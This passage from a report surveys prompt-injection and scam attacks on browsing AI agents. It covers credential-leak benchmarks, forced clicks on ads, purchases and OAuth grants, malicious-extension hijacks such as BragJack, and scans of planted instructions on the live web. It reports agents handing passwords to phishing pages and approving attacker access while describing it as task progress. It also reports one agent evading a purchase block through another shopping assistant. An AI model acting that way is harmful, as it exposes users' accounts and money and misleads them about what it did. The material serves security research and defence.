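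A user's intention can be hard to pin down. In *CredLeakBench*, Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues (2026) gave agents a vault of invented account details for 15 fictional services. In one setting, the user supplied a link and asked the agent to sign in to a named service, but the link led to an impostor. The user had, in a sense, told the agent to type the password there, but intended it for the named service, so a leak in this setting still counts.

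One of the eight kinds of phishing page in the benchmark, which had the correct host name but an unencrypted connection, fits the definition less well. Ahmed and colleagues count a login there as a leak because someone on the network could intercept it, but unless someone does, the password reaches only the service the user intended. When the user asked for the login, Claude Opus 4.8 leaked credentials in 91% of these cases and in 31% of phishing cases overall. Without the unencrypted pages, its overall rate would be about 23%.

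Credentials can leak without an attacker. In a benchmark from the makers of 1Password, a user asked an agent to forward a colleague's meeting notes to a coworker who had joined late. The notes contained database passwords and access keys. Meller (2026), in *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed*, reports that all eight models forwarded these credentials in every run without any warning. The user presumably didn't want to share the passwords. If so, this was credential exfiltration, even though neither the people nor the page involved was malicious.

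Meller also describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6, which had the best safety score of the eight models, fetched the user's real password from a simulated vault, submitted it to a fake login page and only then explained that the address was probably a phishing site. The company sells password managers and has an interest in showing that agents handle passwords badly, but it published the benchmark, so others can check the results.

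Agents can also leak data after recognising a scam. In *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026) sent agents with four different models to 91 fake sites. Each agent carried an invented profile that included a social security number, a payment card and a password. Without privacy advice, the agents gave the attacker at least one such critical item in 54% to 93% of sessions, depending on the model. When told to stop before each submission and consider whether the site was safe, agents still submitted critical data in 36% of the sessions where they had called the site suspicious, compared with 66% of those where they had voiced no suspicion.

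Some of the 91 sites contained planted instructions, so these rates don't purely measure leaks without injection. They also cover more than credentials, since a session counts even if only the social security number leaked. The same models leaked nothing on ten honest sites, which the researchers take as proof that the attacks caused the leaks. But the measure counts only data that reaches an attacker, and an honest site has no attacker, so the result may be weak evidence of how freely the agents filled in forms.

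### Why the rates disagree

Wu, Liu and colleagues found agents to be far more cautious in *ScamWorld* (November 2026). They rebuilt 363 scam websites from reported cases and tested six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The agents went ahead with 28% of the scams that asked for a payment, but only 2% of those that asked for credentials, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. When the user's instructions contained a password, code or recovery phrase, no agent submitted it. The agents in LoginTrap also had the secrets from the start, but they gave them up in most runs.

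GPT-5.6 Luna was tested in two of the studies, with very different results. In ScamWorld it fell for 6% of credential phishing sites. In CredLeakBench it leaked credentials in 50% of phishing cases when the user had asked it to sign in, and in 20% when the user had only asked it to sort through an inbox. Because the model was the same, something about the tests must account for much of that gap. Newer models may well explain part of the overall difference between the studies.

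One likely cause is how visible the fraud was. Wu and colleagues had every scam site show a clear warning sign before the last step, to test the agent's decision rather than its luck. In CredLeakBench, the clue was usually in the page's address, such as a misspelled name or the wrong ending. Ahmed and colleagues found that agents rarely checked the address unless told to.

The other likely cause is the user's request. All seven models in CredLeakBench leaked credentials less often when sorting an inbox than when the user had asked for a login. With a login request, leak rates ranged from 20% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 77% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the small model that Johnson, Pham and Le had attacked. Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 31% with a login request to 2% without one, but it also did not log in for 88% of the genuine account messages in the inbox. The benchmark counts this as a failure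 to be useful, though a user who never asked the agent to sign in might not object.

In ScamWorld, Wu and colleagues found that agents were much more willing to part with money than with passwords. Agents that had noted a specific concern about a site still went ahead in 328 of 1,433 payment cases, but in only 3 of 360 cases that involved credentials, card details or wallet access. Many agents treated the user's request as permission to accept whatever terms the site imposed. The study did not test planted instructions, so its figures don't show how the same models would respond to an attack like LoginTrap.

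## Forced clicks: from unwanted advertisements to approved access

A hijacked agent can harm its user without revealing any secrets. For example, a review planted by an attacker on the pizzeria's menu page could lead the agent to add a case of wine to the basket and pay for it, though the user never asked for wine.

The purchase is a forced click because planted content induced it and the user's task did not call for it. Typing, submitting a form and opening a page also count when they are induced this way, since any of them can do harm.

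### What the task called for

People give agents loose instructions, so it isn't always clear what a task calls for. A user who asks for a large margherita pizza hasn't specified a crust. If a planted review steers the agent to the most expensive crust, the agent has arguably stayed within the request.

Hossen counts an agent's action as authorised only if the user's task named the details of the action, not just its kind. When an agent approves an outside application's access to an account, the details include which application and which account. When an agent registers a webhook (a web address to which a service sends an account's events as they happen), the detail is the address.

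One test shows why checking only the kind of action is not enough. The user asked the agent to approve an application's access to one account, but the page requested access to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the approval for the page's account in all 5 runs. GPT-5.5 submitted none in 8 runs and pointed out the mismatch in its reports. Because the user had asked for an approval, a check that looked only for approvals would have passed all five mistakes.

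Under the strict rule, Hossen counts a webhook registration as unauthorised even when the user told the agent to finish whatever setup steps a guide lists, because the user never chose where the account's data would go. But that user has arguably left the details to the guide, and a reader who takes that view could set aside 20 of the study's 73 successful attacks. In the other 53, the agent approved access when the user had asked only for a summary.

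### Click fraud, clickjacking and request forgery

Click fraud is one of three older attacks that resemble forced clicks. *WebInject* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, 2025) defines it as artificially inflating the number of clicks on an advertisement to generate revenue. A forced click on an advertisement is therefore click fraud only if someone is inflating the count to make money. The usual culprit is the owner of a site that earns money each time a visitor clicks an advertisement there. The clicks may come from paid people, simple bots or hijacked agents.

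In clickjacking, an attacker loads a genuine page inside a disguised frame, so that a person who means to press one thing presses a real button on the hidden page. Hossen considers this the attack most similar to a forced approval, since in both cases the click lands on a real button on the genuine page. The standard defence stops other sites from framing the page, which does nothing against a hijacked agent because the agent opens the page normally. The agent also presses the button despite having its label in its input, while a person being clickjacked can't see what they are pressing.

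Unlike cross-site request forgery, which needs no click on the target site, a forced click presses a real button there, so the usual defence against request forgery does not stop it.

### The authority behind a click

A harness performs every click in much the same way, whether the button closes a banner or approves a stranger's access to a company's accounts. The clicks differ in authority, meaning what the website or computer will do because it treats the click as the user's.

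| Forced click | Authority behind it | Who is likely to lose | What the user can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement | None beyond opening a page | The advertiser, if the click is fraudulent | Usually nothing to undo |
| Follow or like | The user's name on a signed-in account | The user's reputation, and anyone misled by it | The follow or like, once the user notices it |
| Download | Permission to save files on the computer | The user, if the file is malicious and something opens it | The file, if nothing has opened it |
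| Purchase | A signed-in account and a saved means of payment | The user, or whoever refunds the user | The order, if the shop or bank agrees |
| Grant of access | The right to decide who else may use the account | The user, and often an employer | Future access, but not the loss of data already copied |

This section orders forced clicks by how much authority they carry, but the harm in individual cases may not follow that order. An unwanted pizza does less harm than a download that destroys the user's files. The same button can also carry more authority in one browser session than in another, since "Buy now" does little when there is no saved card and no signed-in account.

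Attacks further down the table therefore require the agent to have more access. Any browsing agent can click an advertisement, but it must be in the right signed-in session to let someone into an account.

### Advertisements and pop-ups

Most of the measurements concern the least powerful click. Three studies from 2025 report high success rates, but each counted a different thing.

In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2025) placed deceptive pop-ups on the screens of agents doing 50 easy desktop tasks and 72 easy web tasks. Across five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average attack success rate was 86%.

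That figure is the number of steps in which the agent clicked a pop-up divided by the number in which a pop-up was present, so it is a share of steps rather than tasks. The researchers also did not carry out the clicks, so an agent that clicked a pop-up stayed where it was, usually met another at the next step, and could add several successes to the count in a single task. In real use, the first click would have taken the agent somewhere else.

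In the main test, the attacker also knew what the user had asked for, a large advantage that few advertisers or website owners have. When the attacker could only guess the request from what was on the screen, the average rate fell to about a third. It was 54% for agents that worked from screenshots of a desktop, but only 8% for agents doing web tasks. Labelling the pop-ups as advertisements, as real advertisers commonly do, helped much less, and agents still clicked in 57% to 78% of steps.

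*AdInject* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes a weaker attacker, who can only buy an advertisement. The attacker supplies text, an image and a link, but cannot run code on the page and knows neither the user's request nor the model. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked the advertisement. On VisualWebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, the success rate exceeded 60% in six of the ten combinations of agent, model and page format tested. GPT-4o clicked in 73% to 94% of cases, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 clicked in 31% to 67%.

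UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model built to operate computers, clicked in only 22% of browser tasks on a second benchmark. The researchers suggest that it focuses on the task better than the other models do.

Clicking the advertisement rarely stopped the agent from completing its task. In one GPT-4o set-up, the agent completed 46% of tasks with the advertisement present and 45% without it, so a user who looked only at the result would have had no reason to suspect anything.

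*AdInject*'s attacker is more realistic than the one in the pop-up study, but the experiment left out two steps of a real attack. The researchers delivered the advertisements from their own server, so no advertising platform could reject them. The test also ended when the agent clicked. The researchers plausibly argue that an agent on the attacker's own page would be easier to mislead further, but they did not measure this.

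*WebInject* reports the highest rates, 96% to 98% on five small open models, and assumes the strongest attacker, one who has the model's weights and controls the page, either as its administrator or after breaking into it. The researchers counted a reply as a success if it contained one exact command. By default, the command was a click at a randomly chosen point, whether or not an advertisement or anything else was there, and no browser carried it out. The banner result of Johnson, Pham and Le belongs in the same group because it also required the weights and counted the commands the model produced.

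*WebInject* also tested pop-ups with written instructions, partly modelled on those in the earlier study. They succeeded at most 15% of the time on four of the five models and up to 35% on the fifth. The models, pages and pop-ups all differed from those that produced the 86%, and an average from one set-up is evidently a poor guide to results in another.

The three experiments show that agents often click something designed to deceive them. None included an ordinary advertisement for comparison, so they do not measure how often agents click honest ones.

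### What advertisers lose

The attacker in *AdInject* is the advertiser, who may even have to pay for each click, and the user is endangered by the page that the advertisement opens. In click fraud, an honest advertiser pays for worthless visits and the website's owner collects the money. The success rate of an attack like *AdInject* therefore does not measure advertisers' losses to click fraud.

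Data from real traffic doesn't fill the gap. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the traffic-monitoring company HUMAN found that 85% of agent requests in October 2026 landed on product and search pages. Such pages often carry advertisements, but the figure doesn't measure clicks on them. There is some reason to think that agents usually don't click them, since *Are AI Agents interacting with Online Ads?* (2025) cites an industry analysis which concluded that agents often bypass sponsored listings and banners.

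DoubleVerify, which sells tools for detecting invalid advertising traffic, reports a larger number in *Swat That Bot*, with AI bots accounting for up to 15% of clicks in unprotected media. PPC Land repeated the figure without "up to", which makes a maximum look like an average. The bots included scraping scripts, and DoubleVerify says they were not necessarily fraudulent. A scraper that follows every link on a page will click the advertisements even without planted text.

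HUMAN Security, which also sells protection against invalid clicks, warns against relying on a single headline percentage. Its customers' invalid click rates vary widely, and much of the automated clicking has historically come from known crawlers and from scanners that check advertisements.

Advertisers don't necessarily pay for every bad click either. Osmundson (2026), in *Google Ads Rolls Out New Invalid Traffic Overview Card*, reports that Google Ads now shows advertisers their estimated savings from filtering invalid traffic and the credits issued after billing. Forced clicks would cost advertisers whatever such filters and refunds miss.

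Publishers could also lose money, even if agents click on nothing, because fear of agent traffic can drive advertisers away. One person quoted by Digiday called the problem "more fear right now than reality", but Wohl, speaking for the online magazine Salon, described buyers who stop advertising on a site altogether when they see too many visits that look automated.

None of these figures separates clicks caused by planted text from other clicks. The economic harm of forced ad clicks is therefore an inference from laboratory success rates and the fact that many advertisers pay by the click. The inference may be sound, but nobody has yet measured how large the harm is.

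### Messages in the user's name

There is even less evidence about forced follows and likes. Johnson and colleagues only imagined an attack that would make agents follow an account. However, demonstrations have shown agents doing something similar but more serious, writing to other people as the user. In Brave's demonstration, for example, Comet posted the sign-in code in a Reddit reply.

Zenity demonstrated another attack in August 2026. According to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*, the user asked ChatGPT Atlas to do something routine with a post on X, such as signing up for a newsletter. A comment planted in the thread redirected the agent to WhatsApp's website, where the user was signed in. The agent read the contact list and sent a phishing message to every contact. The messages came from someone the contacts trust, which is much more useful to an attacker than a like.

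The OECD incident monitor's entry on the research, *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026), says that exploiting the flaws directly led to WhatsApp contacts being spammed, and counts this as harm to users. But it also calls the attack a proof of concept, which is evidence of what an attacker could do, not of an attack on the public.

### Downloads and purchases

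*Scamlexity*, from the security company Guardio, describes a forced download and a fraudulent purchase in 2025 tests of Comet. In the download test, the user asked Comet to deal with a message that appeared to come from a doctor's office. A link in the message led to a page with hidden instructions, and Comet clicked a button that downloaded a harmless file.

The demonstration shows that an attacker could get a file onto the computer, which is only part of an infection. Guardio argues that the file could just as easily have been malware, and that is true of the download itself. However, a downloaded file normally does nothing until a person or program opens it, and the demonstration stopped before that point.

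In the purchase test, the user was already on a fake Walmart site and told Comet to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs, Comet put the watch in the basket, filled in the saved address and card details, and completed the order without asking for confirmation. In others, it refused, or stopped and asked the user to finish the checkout. Guardio doesn't say how many runs ended each way.

This result often appears alongside prompt injection, and the user's loss is just as real, but the purchase was not a forced click. The user had asked for it, and the shop contained no planted instructions. Comet failed to notice that the seller was a fraud. Agents in *ScamWorld* sometimes made the same mistake.

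Guardio sells protection against online scams. iTnews' *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say* reports that Comet is said to refuse to enter payment details or complete transactions by itself. That fits the runs in which Comet handed the checkout back to the user, but not the ones in which it paid.

In Zenity's research on Atlas, the hijacked agent made an Amazon purchase that the user had not asked for. SecurityWeek reports that the agent filled a basket and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. A restriction stopped Atlas from pressing the final purchase button, but the agent placed the order through Amazon's own shopping assistant instead.

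OpenAI received the report in January 2026 and acknowledged it. When SecurityWeek wrote about the attack in August, there was still no fix. As with Zenity's earlier work on 1Password, the demonstration has no reported success rate.

Shops would have trouble spotting forced purchases in their own records. *Checkout appears in 25% of AI agent sessions vs 15% for humans* (Rijo, 2026) describes a study by Clarity, Microsoft's analytics service, of visits involving agents in August and September 2026. A checkout appeared in 25% of the visits with an agent and in 15% of those by people alone. But Clarity can't separate the agent's clicks from those the user made after taking over, or show whether the user wanted them. The percentages also seem to be based on about 1.2 million visits, fewer than a quarter of the 5.2 million in the study's headline.

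### A click that lets someone else in

Many services let an outside application into a user's account through a consent screen, usually using the OAuth standard. Consent phishing exploits this screen. Once the account holder approves, the service gives the application a token that lets it access the account without the user's password. The process relies on the account holder being the one who presses the button.

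Hossen tested what an agent does when it can press the button itself. In the first scenario, the user asks the agent to read a page about a billing export and summarise the next steps for a support team. An attacker's two-sentence note on the page leads the agent to a consent page on another origin, where an outside application requests access. In the second scenario, the user asks the agent to complete the pending setup steps in a guide, and the guide supplies the attacker's webhook address.

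Hossen ran the agents in June 2026 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, using the Browser-Use framework. The agents read pages as text and could take up to 12 steps. The server logged every approval or registration, so the count does not depend on the agents' own reports.

All 73 attacks run without a defense succeeded, 55 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 18 with GPT-5.5. In another 70 runs, the service checked each request against the user's task, but the agents submitted the attacker's request just as reliably.

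The note did not tell the agent to ignore its task. In the first scenario, the agents described the approval in their final reports as part of the work. One GPT-5.5 agent said it had verified the request before approving it.

In all 53 cases where an agent approved access, the consent page's label for the requested permission included the word "privileged". In 10 of them, the page also asked the reader to review the request before approving. People might click through such a page too, but Hossen did not test any for comparison.

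The webhook scenario gives the fairest comparison with a harmless note. Agents registered the address in all 20 attack runs and tried to do so in none of the 20 harmless runs. With the two models pooled, exact 95% confidence intervals put the underlying rate at 83% or higher with the attacker's note and 17% or lower without it, so chance can't plausibly explain the difference.

These intervals cover only the variation between repeated runs on the same pages. Hossen's smaller tests suggest that the rate could change a great deal with another task, page or note. On a different version of the pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved access in all 10 runs and GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 4 of 10. The 73 out of 73 result came from a direct note in plain view. With a less direct note in small print, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved access in 4 of 10 runs and GPT-5.4 in none.

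The test service also had no login step and required no second confirmation. Hossen notes that this matches a real service that relies on the user's existing session, but some services require a password or fingerprint again before a sensitive approval, and some require an administrator's consent. The experiment did not test these safeguards. It also ended at the approval, and the server issued no token and sent no data to anyone.

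### Why a grant outlasts the session

An attacker can use a hijacked agent only while it is running. Forcing it to make a purchase yields one order, and forcing it to send messages yields one batch. If the agent is forced to grant access, however, that access continues after the agent has stopped and the user has closed the browser, because the service now accepts the attacker's application or sends data to the attacker's address.

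For an attacker, an application with approved access to an account is in some respects better than a stolen password. A password may be useless without a second factor, such as a code or a fingerprint. When access is approved in a signed-in session, the user has already passed those checks, and the application doesn't have to repeat them. Users who suspect trouble tend to change their password, but on many services that doesn't revoke access already granted. An application with an approved token may also avoid the warning that a sign-in from an unfamiliar device would trigger.

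With a webhook, the attacker never has to connect to the account at all. The service delivers each new event as it happens.

A password usually gives broader access than a grant, because it may open the whole account, including the settings and means of payment, while a grant covers only the permissions on the consent screen. If an attacker gains permission to read a calendar, the harm is minor, but permission to read a mailbox is far worse because it can expose sign-in codes and reset links for other accounts for as long as the grant lasts.

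A token is a credential, so on a live service a forced approval of this kind would also be credential exfiltration, even though the agent never sees or sends the token. A forced webhook registration would not be, because it gives the attacker the account's data but no way to sign in.

Zenity's August research suggests that attackers could gain lasting access through a consumer product too. SecurityWeek describes an attack on Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome that began when the user asked for a summary of recent email. The attacker's code ended up running in the signed-in browser, and the attacker could then share every file in the user's Google Drive with an outside account. Anthropic classified the reports as "informative", which in bug reporting usually means no immediate fix will follow.

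Users can normally revoke a grant, stop sharing a file or delete a webhook in the account's settings, but they first have to know that it exists. In Hossen's undefended runs, the agent did tell the user about the change in its summary, but presented it as progress on the task.

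## Who can put content in front of the agent, and who has done so

In most of the experiments, the researchers put the attack text in front of the agent themselves. A real attacker has to get text onto a page or into a message that the agent will read, and some ways of doing this are much harder than others.

### Five positions for an attacker

The table runs roughly from the least demanding position to the most demanding.

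| Position | What it takes | Attacks that assume it |
|---|---|---|
| Comment, email or invitation | An account on the site, or the user's address | Brave's theft of a sign-in code from Comet; Zenity's attacks on 1Password and Atlas |
| Advertisement | A budget, and an advertisement that passes the platform's review | *AdInject* |
| The attacker's own site | A web address, and some way to bring agents to it | LayerX's BioShocking game |
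| Someone else's site | A break-in, or tampered code that the site's developer uses | EIA; *WebInject*, unless the attacker is the site's own administrator |
| Browser extension | A user who installs it | Johnson, Pham and Le's login test |

The order is debatable in places. Registering a web address is cheaper than most advertising, but a new site has no visitors, while an advertisement appears where people already go. Some attacks also fit more than one row. For example, Hossen's attacker only needs to write text on one page the agent reads, which could be a comment on a support forum or a page on the attacker's own site.

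An attacker in the least demanding position can hijack many current products. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Zenity Labs demonstrated attacks on Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and Copilot in Edge. According to Notebookcheck, the attacks required only an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post.

Email suits an attacker particularly well because the sender chooses the victim, and an agent that reads the message already has access to the mailbox, where sign-in codes and reset links arrive. A comment on a web page can affect only visitors who are using an agent. A spam filter may catch the email, and a moderator may delete the comment. The user also has to ask the agent for something that involves reading the email or comment.

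An attacker who owns a site can publish content there without a moderator's review. Search Engine Journal's *Brave Reveals Systemic Security Issues In AI Browsers* describes research in which malicious sites could hijack the assistants in Comet and Fellou and access the user's email and bank accounts.

HashJack, an attack described by the security company Cato Networks, is hard to place in the table because it uses a legitimate website that the attacker neither owns nor alters. The victim only has to open a link that the attacker has prepared. SlashGear's *AI Browsers Face A New Kind Of Attack* quotes Cato's claim that the technique "can weaponize any legitimate website". The attacker benefits from the site's reputation with about as little effort as it takes to post a comment.

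An attacker in either of the two most demanding positions may not need the agent. Someone who can alter an online shop's code, for example, can copy card numbers as customers type them, even if no one uses an agent. Attacking the agent is worthwhile only if it yields something more.

### What a malicious extension gains from an agent

The same problem affects Johnson, Pham and Le's login test. An extension that can rewrite a login page can usually read that page too, including the password, whether a person or an agent types it. The extension they imagined could have copied the username and password, which would have been more reliable than planting a string for the agent.

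Criminals already use browser extensions to steal. In *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads* (2026), Zanki, of the software security company Socket, identified 18 Chrome extensions and one Edge extension with code for emptying cryptocurrency wallets, stealing credentials and carrying out other attacks. According to The Hacker News' *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Found With Wallet-Stealing and Crypto-Draining Code* (2026), the attacker created 14 of the extensions and bought the other five from their previous owners. The extensions started out harmless, and an update added the malicious code once enough people had installed them. The campaign may have begun in February 2024.

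It is therefore realistic to assume that an attacker can get an extension into someone's browser. But these thieves didn't need a browsing agent.

But an agent may have powers that a malicious extension lacks. Browsers limit what each extension can do. An extension with permission to change web pages, for example, normally can't open the user's files or run programs, but the agent's maker may have given the agent more freedom. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, argues that a malicious page could use such a privileged assistant to do things that a conventional browser would block. By the same reasoning, a malicious extension could too.

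LayerX found a flaw in Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome and named it ClaudeBleed. VPN Central's *Claude Chrome extension flaw lets malicious add-ons hijack AI actions* reports that another extension with no special permissions could use Claude to reach Gmail, Google Drive and private GitHub repositories. Such an extension could not have read any of these on its own.

Another company, Manifold Security, found two flaws in the same product that let a rogue extension obtain data from Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. The company reported both flaws to Anthropic in May 2026. According to Techlicious, Anthropic released eight more versions, the last on 7 July, without fixing either one.

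### BragJack and the Claude Dispatch report

In September 2026, Weizman of Forever Security, which sells protection for computers and other devices, published BragJack, a set of attacks that use a browser extension against five products. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) reports that the extension needed only two common permissions, one of which ad blockers also use. With these, it could give the AI in each product commands as if they came from the product's vendor.

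| Product | What the extension could do through the AI | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Live in Chrome | Read local files, take screenshots, leak the browser profile, switch on the camera and microphone | Google fixed it in January 2026 (CVE-2026-0628, severity 8.8 out of 10) |
| Comet | Control the agent, read local files, take screenshots, leak the browser profile and browsing history | Perplexity paid a $7,000 bounty; no CVE |
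| Edge | Control the agent | Microsoft fixed it in July 2026 (CVE-2026-55945, severity 4.2 out of 10) |
| Opera Neon | Control the agent | Opera paid a $900 bounty; no CVE |
| Claude in Chrome | Control the agent | Anthropic paid a $600 bounty; no CVE |

The Hacker News notes that the Comet, Opera Neon and Claude findings have no CVE (a public reference number for a software flaw) and are based on Forever Security's own account.

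Access to local files, the camera and the microphone supports the reply well, because an extension can't get it just by changing web pages. Control of the agent is less convincing evidence. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, mentions a demonstration in which the agent summarised the user's emails and sent them out. An extension that already had permission to read the mail site could have done that without the agent, but one without that permission would gain access to the emails by controlling the agent.

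In BragJack, an extension could send commands to the AI through a channel that the AI's maker had built for that purpose. A vendor can close such a gap with an ordinary patch, as Google and Microsoft did. This was not indirect prompt injection, in which the AI treats text on a page as an instruction. No comparable patch exists for a model's tendency to follow planted text.

In November, Forever Security reported an attack that went from a browser extension to the whole computer. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) says the attack used Dispatch, a feature for sending tasks from a phone to Claude Desktop. Claude Desktop can run commands on the computer it is installed on, though it is not a browsing agent. An extension that could run scripts on the claude.ai website could give Claude Desktop instructions in the user's name and approve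 Claude's requests for permission.

In the test, Claude hesitated but then installed a software package, which opened the Calculator app. The researchers say an attacker could have used the same step to steal files or install a back door. For the attack to work, the user had to be signed in to both the website and the desktop app, with Dispatch turned on, the computer awake and the app open.

The researchers also say that the extension could reach a second computer signed in to the same account. If someone used one personal account at home and at work, an extension on the home computer might expose the work laptop. The researchers described this case but didn't test it.

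Forever Security reported the flaw on 14 May. Anthropic accepted the report five days later, then closed it as a duplicate of an issue it had found itself. The researchers say Anthropic told them on 13 October that it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of the month. In early November, the researchers said the attack still worked. According to Dispatch's help page, the feature was closed to new users, but some existing users could keep it "for now". The researchers believe that two other Claude features allow the same attack, but their write-up includes no test of either.

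The objection therefore holds for a password on a page that the extension can already read, but not where the agent can reach files, other sites or the computer itself. Johnson, Pham and Le's login test involved a password the extension could already read, so its result shows little about what a malicious extension could gain from an agent with wider powers.

### What people have planted on the live web

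Several teams have looked for injections that people had already put on public websites. The largest published count comes from Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched for nearly 4,000 known phrasings across 1.2 billion web addresses in an October 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Two reviewers then sorted the matches, labelling similar ones in groups. More than half of the Common Crawl matches were false alarms, such as tutorials that quoted an injection as an example.

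This left 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages from Common Crawl. The researchers found another 3,312 through Censys and Shodan, two services that scan for internet-connected servers, for a total of 15,387. Only the Common Crawl figure, about one page in 124,000, indicates how common such text is, because the researchers searched the other two services specifically for pages that contained the phrases.

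That doesn't measure an agent's chance of meeting one, since agents don't visit pages at random. A single comment on a busy page could reach more agents than thousands of obscure pages. But Khodayari and colleagues generally found lower rates on the 10,000 most popular sites than on less popular ones, and comparatively low rates on banking sites.

Much of the text was copied. The researchers sorted the instructions into 363 templates, and 54 of these accounted for 95% of the instances. The most common template, with 3,504 instances, was an attempt to make an AI produce random numbers.

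In the Common Crawl data, site operators had planted 80.6% of the instructions on their own sites. Another 17.6% were in material that other people had supplied to the site, such as job postings and marketplace listings. Only 1.8% were in comments and similar contributions from users. In demonstrations, by contrast, researchers have mostly hijacked products through comments, emails and invitations.

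Part of the difference arises because Khodayari and colleagues used Common Crawl, which includes little material from behind a login. It therefore misses much of social media and contains no private email. The low share of comments is good evidence about open websites but provides almost no evidence about mailboxes.

An instruction in a page's data may also never reach a browsing agent. About half of the 15,387 instances were in HTTP headers, which are information a server sends with a page. A typical browsing agent works from a screenshot or the accessibility tree and doesn't see these headers, so the placement condition fails in at least those cases. Crawlers and data scrapers may read them, and the researchers concluded that these programs were the main targets.

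The count may be too low for other reasons. The search covered known phrasings in text, so it could miss instructions in images, in most languages other than English, or in less familiar words. It would also miss a site that showed the planted text only to certain AI agents. A careful attacker would be more likely to escape the search than a prankster who copied a well-known phrase.

### Pranks, promotion and attempts at theft

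Most of what Khodayari and colleagues found was unrelated to stealing from users. An instance can appear in more than one row of this table.

| Apparent purpose | Instances |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Discouraging the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, source, website or job candidate | 1,521 |
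| Obtaining data | 13 |

Nine of the 13 attempts to obtain data were aimed at the AI's own standing instructions, and only four were aimed at secrets. The researchers had no separate category for payments.

Some of these instructions protect the person who wrote them. A site owner might add one to detect an AI filling in a sign-up form, and a publisher might add one to keep an article out of training data. Unit 42's article on the subject opens with a notice to AI agents not to follow the article's examples.

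Google found a similar mixture in a scan published in April 2026. It searched Common Crawl for known patterns, used its Gemini model to classify the matches and had people review the results. The results included pranks, instructions meant to improve AI summaries, attempts to promote a business and efforts to keep agents away. A small number were meant to steal data, and the example Google shows looks like a website author's experiment. Others were meant to delete files on the user's machine. Google did not find significant numbers of the more advanced attacks that security researchers published in 2025.

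The number of cases that Google classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the underlying counts. A rise from 25 cases to 33 could easily be chance, while a rise from 2,500 to 3,300 would be much harder to dismiss, unless the archive's coverage had changed. The increase is a reason to repeat the scan, but it doesn't show how large the threat is.

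Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, has more examples of attempts to make money. One page advertised military glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its hidden text contained 24 attempts to get an AI ad reviewer to approve the page. Such reviewers are one of the obstacles that the *AdInject* experiment left out, and fooling one would make an ad position easier to obtain. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed ad reviewer.

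Another page promoted a phishing site that imitated a betting platform. In a third case, closer to a forced click, text in a website's code was meant to get an AI to sign the user up for a paid plan. Unit 42 treats this as an attempted unauthorised transaction, but the text was part of a description of the plan, so it could also have been overeager marketing.

The security company Forcepoint reported ten cases from live websites around the time of Google's scan. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes one that contained complete details for a PayPal payment and targeted agents that could make payments. Another tried to steer payments to a donation link. A third seemed to test which AI systems would respond.

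Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* lists payloads whose aims included financial fraud, data destruction and the theft of API keys, which are credentials that programs use to identify themselves to services.

Some press coverage makes these attempts sound successful. SC Media's *AI agents weaponized through indirect prompt injection intrusions* says hidden commands "allowed" the deletion of a backup folder, a $5,000 PayPal payment and the exposure of a secret API key. The other accounts describe what the commands were designed to do, and none reports that a payment was made. SC Media also names GitHub Copilot and Claude Code as targets, which are mainly programming tools.

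Neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint took the use of the same templates on several domains as a sign of organised tools. That is possible, but people also copy phrases they have seen elsewhere. Khodayari and colleagues found the same kind of repetition among thousands of mostly harmless or defensive instructions, and they say their data does not show coordination. Unit 42's parent company and Forcepoint both sell protection against such attacks, which gives them a reason to favour the more alarming explanation.

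### No confirmed victim

None of this work, which runs to November 2026, identifies a person whose browsing agent gave up a credential or made a harmful click because of text an attacker planted. Google, Unit 42, Forcepoint, and Khodayari and colleagues studied website content. They could establish that someone had planted an instruction and could often guess why, but they could not tell whether an agent later followed it while using a real user's accounts.

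Unit 42 writes that indirect prompt injection is "being actively weaponized", a fair description of pages evidently written to cheat someone. But Unit 42 graded each case's severity by the attacker's intent, partly because it had little information about which techniques had succeeded. An attempt to delete a database therefore counts as critical even if no AI has ever acted on it. When Khodayari and colleagues tried a sample of the instructions on 13 models, the models did not follow most of them.

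The attacks on Comet, Atlas and other consumer products succeeded, but researchers carried them out to show they were possible. The Hacker News describes the BragJack findings as demonstrations, not attacks seen in the wild, and also says the researchers reported no real attacks through Dispatch.

Real victims may still exist. The live-web studies examined websites and the demonstrations examined products, so neither would find a theft recorded only in a police report, a bank's fraud records or a vendor's private logs.

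### Why a victim might leave no trace

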